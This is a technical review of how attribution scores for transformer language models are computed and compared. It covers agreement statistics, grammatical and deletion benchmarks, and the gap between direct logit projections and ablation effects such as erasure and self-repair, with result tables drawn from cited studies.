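In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) drop the special tokens after computing the scores, which is sensible if the question is about words. The remaining scores no longer sum to the logit, so readers need to know how much of the total came from the dropped tokens. If [CLS] contributes 1.2 of a total of 2, the comparison covers only 0.8.

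The layer also matters, because [CLS]'s share can change from one layer to the next, as it did in the two-token example. Two heat maps from the same method can therefore look unrelated if they come from different layers.

Rescaling can also bias a test meant to decide between two methods. In soft deletion tests, each word's score, scaled to between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping that word. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that methods with higher average scores therefore keep more of the text. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 keep 2.4 of three words on average, while scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 keep 0.6, even though both sets rank the words in the same order. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words.

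### Three statistics, three verdicts

The *Pearson* correlation measures how closely two lists of scores follow a straight line. The *Spearman* correlation applies the same formula to their ranks. *Top-k overlap* is the share of the *k* highest-scoring words that the lists have in common. All three can give different verdicts on the same pair of lists. The table compares the scores 5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the words of a six-word sentence with three alternatives:

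| Second list | Pearson | Spearman | Top-1 overlap | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.14 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.5, 5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, Pearson is high because the same word dominates both lists, and Spearman is low because the five minor words are in reverse order. The middle row swaps the two highest scores, and the bottom row swaps the two lowest. Spearman gives both swaps the same value, which *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) criticises because a swap at the top matters more.

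*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) argues for Pearson correlation over Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, because tiny differences between nearly equal scores can reorder many words. This argument is good when the small scores are mostly noise. It is weaker for checking whether two methods agree beyond the most obvious word, since one large score can determine Pearson almost by itself.

Overlap measures often ignore the signs of scores. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a set of agreement measures that rank words by absolute score. Two methods that gave every word scores of equal size but opposite sign would have perfect top-*k* overlap, although a related measure that also compares signs would detect the disagreement.

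The overlap expected by chance between two sets of *k* tokens depends on the length of the text. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) used texts of 5 to 113 tokens, with an average of 21. Two random choices of four tokens from a 21-token text overlap by 19% on average. In a five-token text, any two choices of four share at least three tokens, so they overlap by at least 75%.

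### Agreement from the wrong source

Pooling words from many sentences can create a correlation between two methods' scores that exists within none of the sentences. Suppose one method scores the three words of a sentence 1, 2, 3 and the other scores them 3, 2, 1. For a second sentence, the first method gives 11, 12, 13 and the other gives 13, 12, 11. The correlation is −1 within each sentence but 0.95 over all six words.

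Pooling word scores from different sentences into one correlation is likely to overstate how well two methods agree if both conserve the logit. If the logit is 6 in one sentence and 36 in another, each method's scores must add up to 6 in the first and 36 in the second, however the method divides them among the words. The pooled correlation then largely measures differences between the logits. Computing the correlation within each sentence and averaging the results avoids this, although values from very short sentences are noisy. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole sentences, because the scores of words in the same sentence are not independent.

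Tokens with scores near zero can inflate agreement just as much. Adding 17 padding tokens that both methods score as zero to the earlier lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 raises Pearson from −1 to 0.67 and Spearman from −1 to 0.98. The increase reflects correct agreement that padding doesn't matter, which isn't what the comparison is meant to test. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation* reduces the problem for its overlap measure by leaving out tokens that no method places in its top *k*.

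Two methods may also agree because both favour certain positions. Suppose one method scores four successive words 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, and the other scores them 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5. The correlation is 0.67. Subtracting each word's position (1, 2, 3, 4) from its scores leaves remainders that are exact opposites, so the positive correlation comes entirely from both methods scoring later words higher.

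Kamp and colleagues tested whether attribution methods favour certain positions by training BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, which the models predicted no better than chance. They then recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest. On sequences of full stops and commas, ModernBERT's plain gradients strongly favoured the start. On a scale from 0 (no preference for any position) to 1 (the maximum), their preference measured 0.66, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients.

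In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose preferred positions differed most from the others' was also the most biased. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an outlier may be more likely to be unreliable. But a strongly biased method will automatically be an outlier if most methods are close to unbiased. The outlier could even be the best method if most of the others shared a bias.

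Word frequency can have the same effect. NormXLogit, for example, favours rarer words, whose embeddings tend to be longer. If another method also scores rare words highly, perhaps because they are often informative, the two will correlate even if they rank the rare words within a given sentence differently. A user can check for this by comparing words of similar frequency, or by using a regression to remove the effects of frequency and position before computing the correlation.

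### Two baselines

A *permutation baseline* shows how much agreement to expect by chance. The user shuffles one method's scores among the words of each sentence, recomputes the agreement, and repeats this many times. Two random rankings of a six-word sentence have the same top word one time in six, so 100 such sentences give about 17 matches on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7. A result of 40 matches would be far more than chance. Top-3 overlap in a six-word sentence averages 1/2 after shuffling, so the 1/3 in the table above is below chance.

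Two methods can agree because both give higher scores to words in certain positions or of certain frequencies. Ordinary shuffling doesn't rule this out, because it destroys those patterns too. One way to control for position is to pair one method's scores for a sentence with the other's scores for a different sentence of the same length. If the correlation is 0.5 for matching sentences and 0.4 for mismatched ones, most of the agreement doesn't depend on the particular sentence. To control for frequency, one can shuffle scores only among words of similar frequency.

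A *random-weights baseline* tests whether the agreement depends on what the model has learned. The user replaces the trained weights with random ones, computes both scores on the randomised model and measures their agreement again. This adapts a check by Adebayo and colleagues, included in Sarpong and Commey's survey, which tests whether a heat map changes substantially when the weights are randomised. If it doesn't, the heat map can't be explaining what the model learned.

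If the correlation is 0.7 in both the trained model and the randomised one, the agreement probably comes from the architecture or from similarities between the formulas. In the one-layer model with frozen attention, for example, relevance and source-token contributions match for any weights, so their correlation is always 1. If the correlation fell from 0.7 to 0.1 when the weights were randomised, the architecture and formulas couldn't fully explain the agreement. The scores could still be unfaithful, because both methods can be wrong about a trained model in the same way.

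A related check is to train the model on shuffled labels, which keeps the training procedure the same but removes any real connection between text and label. Sarpong and Commey consider both checks necessary but not sufficient.

It also helps to know how consistent each method's scores are. If integrated gradients scores from 20 steps have a correlation of only 0.8 with scores from 300 steps, a correlation of 0.75 between the 20-step scores and a direct projection may be close to the highest possible.

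### What a paper must report

Before calling two methods substantively in disagreement, Sarpong and Commey would check that they explain the same output at the same granularity, use comparable baselines and definitions of a missing feature, and have small approximation errors. Direct projections have no baseline and no definition of a missing word, so they can't meet all of these conditions. A paper that uses them should instead state which effects they omit. For its comparison to be interpretable, it needs to report:

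- **Target:** the logit, logit difference or probability that each method explains, and the rival answer if there is one.
- **Scores:** the type of direct projection, the layer and position it comes from, and the attribution method with its baseline or propagation rules.
- **Simplifications:** whether attention and normalisation are frozen, where the biases go, and how much of the output the scores leave unassigned.
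- **Aggregation:** how vector entries become token scores and subword pieces become words, and whether signs survive.
- **Exclusions:** which special or padding tokens are left out, and what share of the total score they held.
- **Statistic:** the measure of agreement, the value of *k*, whether the figure is pooled or averaged within sentences, and its uncertainty.
- **Baselines:** agreement after shuffling, with controls for position and frequency, agreement in a model with random weights, and each method's agreement with a more precise run of itself.

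## Which scores find the tokens that matter?

Abbasi and colleagues masked the tokens that LogAt ranked highest in a set of film-review sentences, which lowered BERT's confidence in its prediction by an average of 36.4 percentage points. Masking the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered it by 36.7 points. By this test, the two methods are almost equally good at finding tokens that matter to the prediction, but the results don't show whether they found the same ones. In "The plot drags but the acting is superb," one method might pick "superb" and the other "acting", and the drops could still be similar.

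Most published comparisons rank methods against a common test and don't measure how much the methods agree with each other. Such a test needs something to treat as the truth, usually either a grammatical annotation or the effect of removing tokens.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues used sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, such as "has" and "have". Each method explains the logit difference between the form the model chose and the other form. A parser, a program that labels grammatical relations, identifies the verb's subject, and a method does well if it gives the subject the highest score. The benchmark has about 29,000 examples from natural text, and the results cover only those where the model chose the right form.

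The *reciprocal rank* of the subject is 1 if its score is the highest in the sentence, ½ if it is second and ¼ if it is fourth. The table gives the mean for each method:

| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient size | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
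| GPT2-small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit, which traces direct logit projections back to the input tokens, is the best method on both GPT-2 models, while AttnLRP is the best on both Llama models. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, since the models are built from mostly similar components.

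In the table, ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP, which both freeze attention, beat AttnLRP on GPT-2 and lose to it on Llama. The reversal therefore seems to have more to do with how the methods treat attention than with whether they use direct projections or relevance propagation.

The special token that Llama's tokeniser puts at the start of every text may contribute to the gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP. In a handful of example heat maps for the smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both this token and the subject. But if the token only pushed the subject from first place to second, the subject would still be in the top two. ALTI-Logit ranked the subject in the top two in 69% of that model's sentences and AttnLRP did so in 88%, so the special token can explain only part of the gap.

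The choice of measure can also change the ranking. One alternative counts a token as correct if it is part of the subject and has a positive score, or is outside the subject and has a score of zero or below. By this measure, gradient × input came first on every model, and all the other methods did worse than random scores. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure wrongly assumes scores must change sign at the edge of the subject.

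### Is grammar what the model used?

Even AttnLRP gave the subject only 39% of its positive relevance on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 13% for random scores. The other 61% might be an error or might accurately reflect what the model used. For example, in "These reports on the storm", the word "These" also shows that the verb should be plural. If the model relied on "These", a method that correctly credited that word would score lower on this test.

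Scoring only the examples a model gets right doesn't ensure that the model used the subject to choose the verb form. When another noun is closer to the verb and has the same number as the subject, a model that relied on the closer noun would still choose the right form. A faithful explanation would then highlight that noun, which is the wrong word by the benchmark's standard.

The annotations can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues used the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even if it belonged to another verb. In "When the guests arrive, the host opens the door," the answer for "opens" would be "guests" instead of "host". ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT2-small with those annotations and 0.81 on the new benchmark. Arras and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotation error, although they also removed some invalid and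 trivial examples. The difference is larger than the gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on either GPT2-small or the smaller Llama model. The new annotations may contain parser errors, though the researchers doubt that these noticeably affect the comparison.

When attribution scores match grammar poorly, the mismatch can reflect how the model makes predictions. In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) split the final hidden states of OPT-125M, a small language model, into one part per input token. The earlier words that contributed most to each prediction were grammatically related to the predicted word 56% of the time, compared with 29% for words chosen at random. A stronger factor was how often the two words occur together, as with "wedding" and "groom".

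For personal pronouns, the top-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person or thing in only 27% of cases, compared with 37% for choosing the most recent pronoun. An annotation benchmark would count this as a failure of the score, while Oh and Schuler conclude that the model doesn't mainly use those earlier mentions to predict pronouns. The percentages alone don't show which reading is right. In the agreement benchmark, scores explain the difference between two forms of one verb. This should at least reduce the influence of words that often occur together, because both forms tend to appear near similar words.

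Abbasi and colleagues ran their own annotation test on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, using constructed sentences in which one word determines the right answer, such as "sister" in "The sister of doctors writes". In almost every layer, NormXLogit gave that word a larger share of its total score than did three methods that track how attention mixes information between positions.

However, projecting onto the word "plural" did even better than projecting onto the correct answer. In layer 7 its average precision was 0.50, equivalent to always ranking a single annotated word second. The model was choosing between words such as "writes" and "write", so the score for "plural" doesn't explain its choice. Projecting onto "plural" probably does well because vectors at words that carry grammatical number tend to resemble it. A method can therefore do well on an annotation test by finding words of the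 right kind, whether or not the model used them.

### Deleting the highest-ranked words

Deletion tests replace the annotator with the model. For several values of *K*, Abbasi and colleagues removed the *K*% of tokens that a method ranked highest and measured

*average of [p(x) − p(x without the top K%)]*

where *p* is the probability of the model's original verdict. They then averaged the results over *K*. BERT and DeBERTa, a similar model, have a mask token that can replace a word. LLaMA 2 doesn't, so there the researchers deleted the words outright.

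On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, removing the tokens that LogAt ranked highest lowered LLaMA 2's probability by 0.341. Removing random tokens lowered it by 0.256, and removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered it by only 0.220. Integrated gradients may have done worse than chance because the researchers summed the absolute values of its scores over the embedding dimensions, which loses the sign. On a positive review, it could then rank "drags" near the top, even though deleting that word makes the model more confident. LogAt kept its signs, so it put evidence for the verdict first. LLaMA 2's result may therefore be due more to the lost signs than to the use of gradients. The researchers also used 25 steps for integrated gradients on this model instead of their usual 50.

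DecompX, a method designed for BERT-like models, carries a separate vector for each token through the network. On BERT it outperformed both LogAt and integrated gradients, lowering the probability by 0.574, compared with 0.364 and 0.367 respectively.

The same tests can be scored by accuracy, the share of verdicts that are still correct after the removals. In the table, a better method has a larger drop in probability and a lower accuracy. The other two tasks are to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

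| Task and model | Drop, LogAt | Drop, integrated gradients | Accuracy, LogAt | Accuracy, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, LLaMA 2 | 0.341 | 0.220 | 76.8% | 82.2% |
| SST-2, DeBERTa | 0.377 | 0.346 | 79.1% | 74.9% |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.364 | 0.367 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| MNLI, LLaMA 2 | 0.518 | 0.448 | 55.4% | 52.3% |
| MNLI, DeBERTa | 0.548 | 0.571 | 59.9% | 50.3% |
| MNLI, BERT | 0.566 | 0.466 | 54.5% | 48.6% |
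| QNLI, LLaMA 2 | 0.378 | 0.336 | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| QNLI, DeBERTa | 0.435 | 0.381 | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.394 | 0.364 | 74.5% | 71.1% |

LogAt wins seven of the nine comparisons on probability but only one on accuracy. NormXLogit beats integrated gradients in the same eight cases on both measures. The paper describes the two measures as consistent, which is true for NormXLogit but not for LogAt.

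The two results can both be right. A fall in probability from 99% to 55% is 44 points but leaves the prediction unchanged, while a 10-point fall from 55% to 45% changes it. Anyone claiming that LogAt beats integrated gradients therefore has to say which measure they are using.

### What deletion does to a sentence

Deleting words at random lowered LLaMA 2's confidence on SST-2 by a quarter, and a large part of the drop for any method may therefore come from deletion itself. LogAt beat random deletion by only 0.085. On BERT, DecompX beat random masking by 0.329.

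Subtracting the random result doesn't fully correct for the damage, because some deletions leave stranger text than others. Without "plot", "acting" and "superb", the review reads "The drags but the is". Without "but", "is" and the second "the", it reads "The plot drags acting superb", which is closer to normal English. A method that favours content words could therefore score well by producing inputs the model can't handle.

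One baseline ranks words only by the length of their input embeddings, ignoring context. Removing the words it selected lowered LLaMA 2's probability on SST-2 by 0.299, a larger drop than any of the three gradient methods produced. The baseline also did best on DeBERTa in a task that asks how similar two sentences are, where it reduced the correlation with the right answers to 0.199. LogAt reduced it only to 0.423, and random removal to 0.430. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the sentences in a pair often begin alike and differ in rarer words near the end, which tend to have longer embeddings.

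Masking replaces a word with a symbol that doesn't normally appear in real reviews, while deletion removes the word and shifts the position of every later one. The results for BERT and LLaMA 2 therefore come from somewhat different tests.

Removing words one at a time keeps the text closer to normal, but it can miss words that matter when either one is enough to produce the same output. Abbasi and colleagues give the example "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad." Suppose the logit for "negative" is 4 if the sentence contains "mediocre", "bad" or both, and 0 if it contains neither. Removing either word alone doesn't change the logit, so each word gets a score of 0, but removing both lowers it by 4. A method that gave each word a score of 2 would correctly identify the pair that matters, even though it would disagree completely with the single-removal scores.

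### Removing one token at a time

You et al. used these single removals, known as *leave-one-out*, as their reference. They blocked BERT's attention to each token in turn and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. To avoid the problems of pooling words from different sentences, they computed the Pearson correlation between these changes and a method's token scores separately for each text, then averaged the correlations.

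They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the highest-scoring tokens and once with the lowest-scoring. Removing the least relevant tokens first should keep the model's output high for longer. The *deletion gap* is the average output when the least relevant tokens are removed first minus the average when the most relevant are removed first, so a larger gap is better. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, while IMDB contains whole reviews.

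| Method | SST correlation | SST deletion gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, freezing attention makes relevance propagation match leave-one-out much better. On IMDB, it makes almost no difference. You et al. suggest this may be because longer texts contain more correlated words.

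The deletion gaps cast doubt on leave-one-out as a standard. On IMDB, its gap is less than half that of either version of relevance propagation. If leave-one-out measured importance correctly, it should have been hard to beat. Redundant words would produce this result, since a long negative review may criticise the film a dozen times, leaving no single word essential. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the cumulative test on IMDB removed blocks of 16 tokens. On SST, AttnLRP has the lower correlation with leave-one-out but the slightly larger deletion gap.

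To find out where the difference arises, You and colleagues froze attention in only some layers of AttnLRP. On SST, freezing layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest increase for any single layer. Freezing the first six layers raised it to 0.29, while freezing the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from freezing all twelve. They conclude that passing relevance through softmax does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

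The IMDB results support this only in part. Freezing the first seven, eight or nine layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30. Freezing just the last two lowered it to 0.20 but increased the deletion gap from 6.36 to 6.67, so the same change made the scores worse by one test and better by the other. On SST, the deletion gap was 0.98 with attention frozen in every layer but the first, and 0.79 with the first frozen as well. AttnLRP's 0.83 lies between them, so whether freezing attention beats AttnLRP on this test depends on whether the first layer is included.

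Integrated gradients did so badly here that its scores may have sign errors. Abbasi et al. found that it did clearly better than chance on BERT with similar sentences. You et al. rescaled each method's scores to sum to 1. If they divided by the signed sum, a negative sum would reverse the sign of every score. Integrated gradients scores can easily have a negative sum, because the baseline may have the higher logit. Texts with reversed signs would then cancel out the others in the average. This would also explain the negative deletion gap on IMDB, where removing the words scored least important did more damage than removing those scored most important.

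### Undoing a language model's mistakes

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors that Qwen3 language models made in following instructions, mathematics, coding and long tasks with tools. For each error, they identified the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the model's course. They then used attribution scores to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits.

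In one case, a user asked the model to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model used a comma. The gradient method put most weight on words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". CP-LRP and AttnLRP gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas".

On 60 randomly selected errors, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient method. AttnLRP and CP-LRP, both versions of relevance propagation, succeeded every time, while the gradient method failed in two cases. AttnLRP's scores were also slightly more concentrated: its top ten content tokens held 52% of the total, compared with 51% for CP-LRP. Tan and colleagues call the difference between the two versions marginal and say that either would suit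 their purpose.

This near tie contrasts with the correlations of 0.52 and 0.22 on SST. The difference in models probably doesn't fully explain this, because AttnLRP clearly beat CP-LRP on Llama in the verb test, and Llama is much more like Qwen3 than BERT is. The tests also differ, since a correlation with leave-one-out depends on the scores of all the tokens, while this test depends only on the first few. Every method needs at least one token, so averages of 1.7 and 2.0 leave little room for a difference.

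The test is also fairly easy to pass. Any token other than the original error counts as a success, even another wrong one, and masking a token may work only because it disrupts the model. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, which would show how often that happens. The errors are also a selected group, because only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a suitable pair of tokens. This was mostly because the researchers required the alternative token to lead the model to a correct answer.

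The choice of alternative seems to have only a modest effect on which tokens score highest. When Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives in 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same.

### When the scores explain a probe

In the tests so far, the scores explain the model's own output, but direct projections can also explain a probe trained on the model's internal vectors. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to recognise the relation between two people or things in a text, such as parent and child. The probes read what the attention heads add to the residual stream just before the model names the second person or thing.

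Their *TokenScore* splits the probe's decision among the source tokens. It is computed like a source-token contribution, except that the projection uses the probe's weights for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. Using this score, they found that only a small share of the probes' errors seemed to come from relying on superficial word cues.

In a separate comparison, probes chose among five relations, with five examples of each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Probes that read each head's full contribution were right 90% to 91% of the time on four models. Probes that read only what each head drew from the last token of the first name were right about 65% of the time. Much of the usable evidence therefore comes from other positions.

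Popovič and Färber stress that these scores explain the probe's decision and not the language model's computation. The same was true of Xie and Al-Moubayed's probe scores. A deletion test for TokenScore should therefore measure changes in the probe's output.

### Do the methods choose the same words?

Two methods' scores on the same test sometimes limit how much the methods can agree. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP put the verb's subject among its top two tokens in 88.4% of sentences, and ALTI-Logit did so in 69.0%. Both methods therefore did so in between 57.4% and 69.0% of sentences. Such limits can't be calculated from deletion results, because many different sets of words can produce the same drop when deleted.

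Oh and Schuler correlated their token attribution score with attention weights and gradient sizes. To score a context token, they project its part of the final hidden state onto the output weights, subtract the result from the logits, and record how much the log probability of the next word falls. They computed the correlations over more than 160 million pairs of context token and predicted token in one collection of texts and 26 million in another.

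The correlations were weak, though stronger for gradients than for attention weights. Oh and Schuler took this as a sign that their score captures something the older measures don't. They also noted that gradients of the log probability shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and one context token accounts for the entire logit difference between them. If the model gives its preferred word a probability of 95%, removing that token's contribution lowers the probability to 50%, a drop of 0.93 in log probability on the base-2 scale they use. If the model starts at 99.9%, the drop is almost the same, at 1.00. But the gradient includes a factor of 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.05 to 0.001.

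Pooling all the predictions makes this worse. Two methods could rank the context tokens identically for every prediction and still have a low pooled correlation if one gives tiny scores whenever the model is confident. Gradient sizes are also never negative, while the decomposition scores can be.

A close variant of the gradient method would have agreed with the decomposition exactly. Oh and Schuler hold the attention weights and the normalisation scale constant and replace each MLP activation function with its tangent line, which makes the logits linear in the token vectors. Gradient × input with attention and normalisation frozen must therefore give the same contributions. The weak correlations reflect the choices to let attention and the scale vary, to explain a log probability and to discard the signs. They aren't evidence that gradients and decompositions of the hidden state generally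 find different tokens.

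## Do direct projections predict the effect of changing the model's components?

Checking token relevance against direct projections makes sense only if the projections reflect how the model reaches its output. The projections of all the terms sum exactly to the logit. But later layers also use each component's output, so removing a head that contributes 3 to the logit may not lower the logit by 3. Researchers therefore test projections by changing a head or an MLP and measuring the effect on the model's output. One such test found close agreement and another found none, and the tests can also be flawed.

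### Direct and total effects

The *direct effect* of a component is what its own output adds to the logit while every later component's output stays the same. Direct logit attribution measures exactly this, provided the normalisation scale stays fixed too. The *total effect* also includes the response of later layers. Let *c* be what the component adds at the read position, *mₖ* what a later component *k* adds there, and *mₖ′* what *k* would add if the first component were gone. At a fixed scale,

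*total effect = w·c + Σₖ w·(mₖ − mₖ′)*

where *w* again holds the output weights. The sum can raise a small direct effect or cancel a large one:

| What a later component does | Direct effect | Later response | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the output into evidence for the answer | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Erases the output | 3 | −2.7 | 0.3 |
| Takes over if the output is missing | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

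The first row is the earlier two-coordinate example, in which an MLP supplied the whole logit using information from an earlier layer. In the second row, a later head normally writes −2.7 but writes nothing when there is nothing to erase. In the third row, a backup head normally writes 0.5 but writes 3 when the first head is missing.

It is hard to tell erasure from backup by total effects alone. In the normal run, however, the two components together contribute 0.3 to the logit under erasure and 3.5 under backup. A projection of 3 is therefore misleading for the head whose output is erased, but it fairly describes where the logit came from for the head with a backup, even though the model could have produced a similar logit without that head.

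To measure a total effect, researchers replace the component's output and let the rest of the model run. *Ablation* replaces it with something uninformative, such as zeros or the component's average output over many texts. *Activation patching* replaces it with the component's output on a different input, such as the film review with "dull" in place of "superb".

Zeroing a head's output and patching it can have different effects on the logit. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit on both versions of the review and no later component responds to it. Zeroing its output lowers the logit by 3, while patching in its output from the other version leaves the logit unchanged. The effect of patching should be compared with the projection of the difference between the head's two outputs, and that projection is 0 here.

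### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components free up space in the residual stream by clearing what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small GPT-2-style model with four layers. To track how much of a head's output *b* survives in a later residual stream *a*, they used the *projection ratio*:

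*PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²*

If a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is later (0.2, 7), the ratio is 0.1, so a tenth of what the head wrote remains.

They computed this ratio on 300 samples of the model's training data. For one head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. The third layer's attention block then reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head, and together they typically removed 90.7% of its output.

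The heads' outputs could have pointed in opposite directions by coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the input used to compute the six heads' value vectors, leaving everything else unchanged. This raised the ratio after the third layer's attention from 0.12 to 0.91. The six heads were evidently reading the first head's output and writing its negative.

They next computed direct projections onto the logit difference between the model's two most likely next words. The first head's projection had a correlation of −0.70 with the projection of the part of the six erasing heads' output that depended on the first head. For each logit that direct logit attribution credited to the first head, the erasing heads contributed −0.61 on average. A full list of projections would include both contributions and still add up to the right total, but a user who looked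 only at the highest-scoring heads would credit the first head with evidence that mostly never reached the output.

Finally, they wrote prompts to exploit this. The first head's output happens to point towards the word "bottom", so they used the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model's logit for "bottom" was 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and the head's projection also favoured "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its projection stayed almost the same across 300 replacements. The same change greatly altered the projections of the other heads that scored highest on such prompts.

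So the head wasn't using the cupboard to choose "bottom". This alone doesn't show that the head's contribution disappeared, since a constant push towards "bottom" would still raise that logit if nothing removed it. The projection ratio is the evidence that the contribution disappeared. The cupboard test also measured changes in the head's projection, not in the model's preference. Ablating the head and checking whether "bottom" stayed 1.07 logits ahead would have been more direct.

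Janiak and colleagues stress that they studied one head in one model. They recommend using activation patching alongside projections and averaging projections over prompts with different correct answers, which should cancel a constant preference like this one.

Relevance propagation can account for erasure better than direct projection, because it passes relevance back to a head through later heads as well as directly. With attention and normalisation frozen, the erased head in the table would receive a relevance of 3 − 2.7 = 0.3. This would disagree with the head's direct projection, but it would better predict the effect of removing the head.

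### When the model compensates

In *self-repair*, ablating a component changes the output surprisingly little because other parts of the model compensate. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) summarises several earlier findings of this kind. Some attention heads suppress signals from earlier layers and suppress them less once those layers are ablated. McGrath and colleagues, who called self-repair the Hydra effect, found MLP neurons that do the same. These cases follow the arithmetic of erasure in the table, so some apparent self-repair may occur just because a component that erases a signal has nothing left to erase.

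Rushing and Nanda showed that normalisation can also compensate for removing a component. Suppose a component contributes (3, 4) to a final hidden state of (6, 8), and the model divides that state by its length, 10. With output weights of (1, 0), the logit is 0.6, and the component's projection, also divided by 10, is 0.3. Removing the component leaves (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the logit is still 0.6. The smaller divisor makes up for the whole loss of 0.3 without any response from later components.

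Edin and colleagues add a third form, which occurs inside softmax. Blocking one position moves its attention to the others, as in the two-token example. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions whose value vectors both project to 1, and ignores a third whose value vector projects to 0. Blocking either of the first two leaves the head's contribution to the logit at 1, and only blocking both reduces it to 0.

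Gradients miss the effect too. If *aⱼ* is the attention score of position *j*, *sⱼ* its weight after softmax and *gⱼ* the gradient of the logit *z* with respect to that weight, then

*∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(gⱼ − Σₖ sₖgₖ)*

The bracket compares position *j* with the weighted average of all the positions. In the example, both are 1, so the gradient is zero and gives no credit to earlier components that made the head attend to these two positions by shaping its queries and keys. Source-token contributions assign 0.5 to each position, but they hold the attention weights fixed, so they also give those components no credit for directing attention.

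Edin and colleagues tested for softmax self-repair in Llama-3.2-1B on a fact-checking dataset by ablating a head's two largest attention scores, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They examined only cases where several positions contributed substantially, where redundancy is most likely, so the result shows that self-repair happens but not what share of the model's attention it affects.

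GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass in three ways. It freezes the normalisation scale, splits gradients equally at products as AttnLRP does, and recomputes softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the attention weights. At GIM's temperature of 2, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third position then lowers the weighted average subtracted in the softmax gradient by more, so the gradient for each of the first two at least doubles. Edin and colleagues report that, on models from three families, GIM did better in deletion tests than the other gradient-based methods they tried, including integrated gradients and AttnLRP.

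They say that ablations and ordinary gradients underestimate the importance of redundant attention scores, but that depends on what importance means. In the example, either position was sufficient on its own, so neither was necessary, as with "mediocre" and "bad" in the earlier review. An ablation effect of zero correctly shows that the ablated position wasn't necessary. It would be wrong only as a measure of how much the position contributed to the original output.

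### A negative result in two reward models

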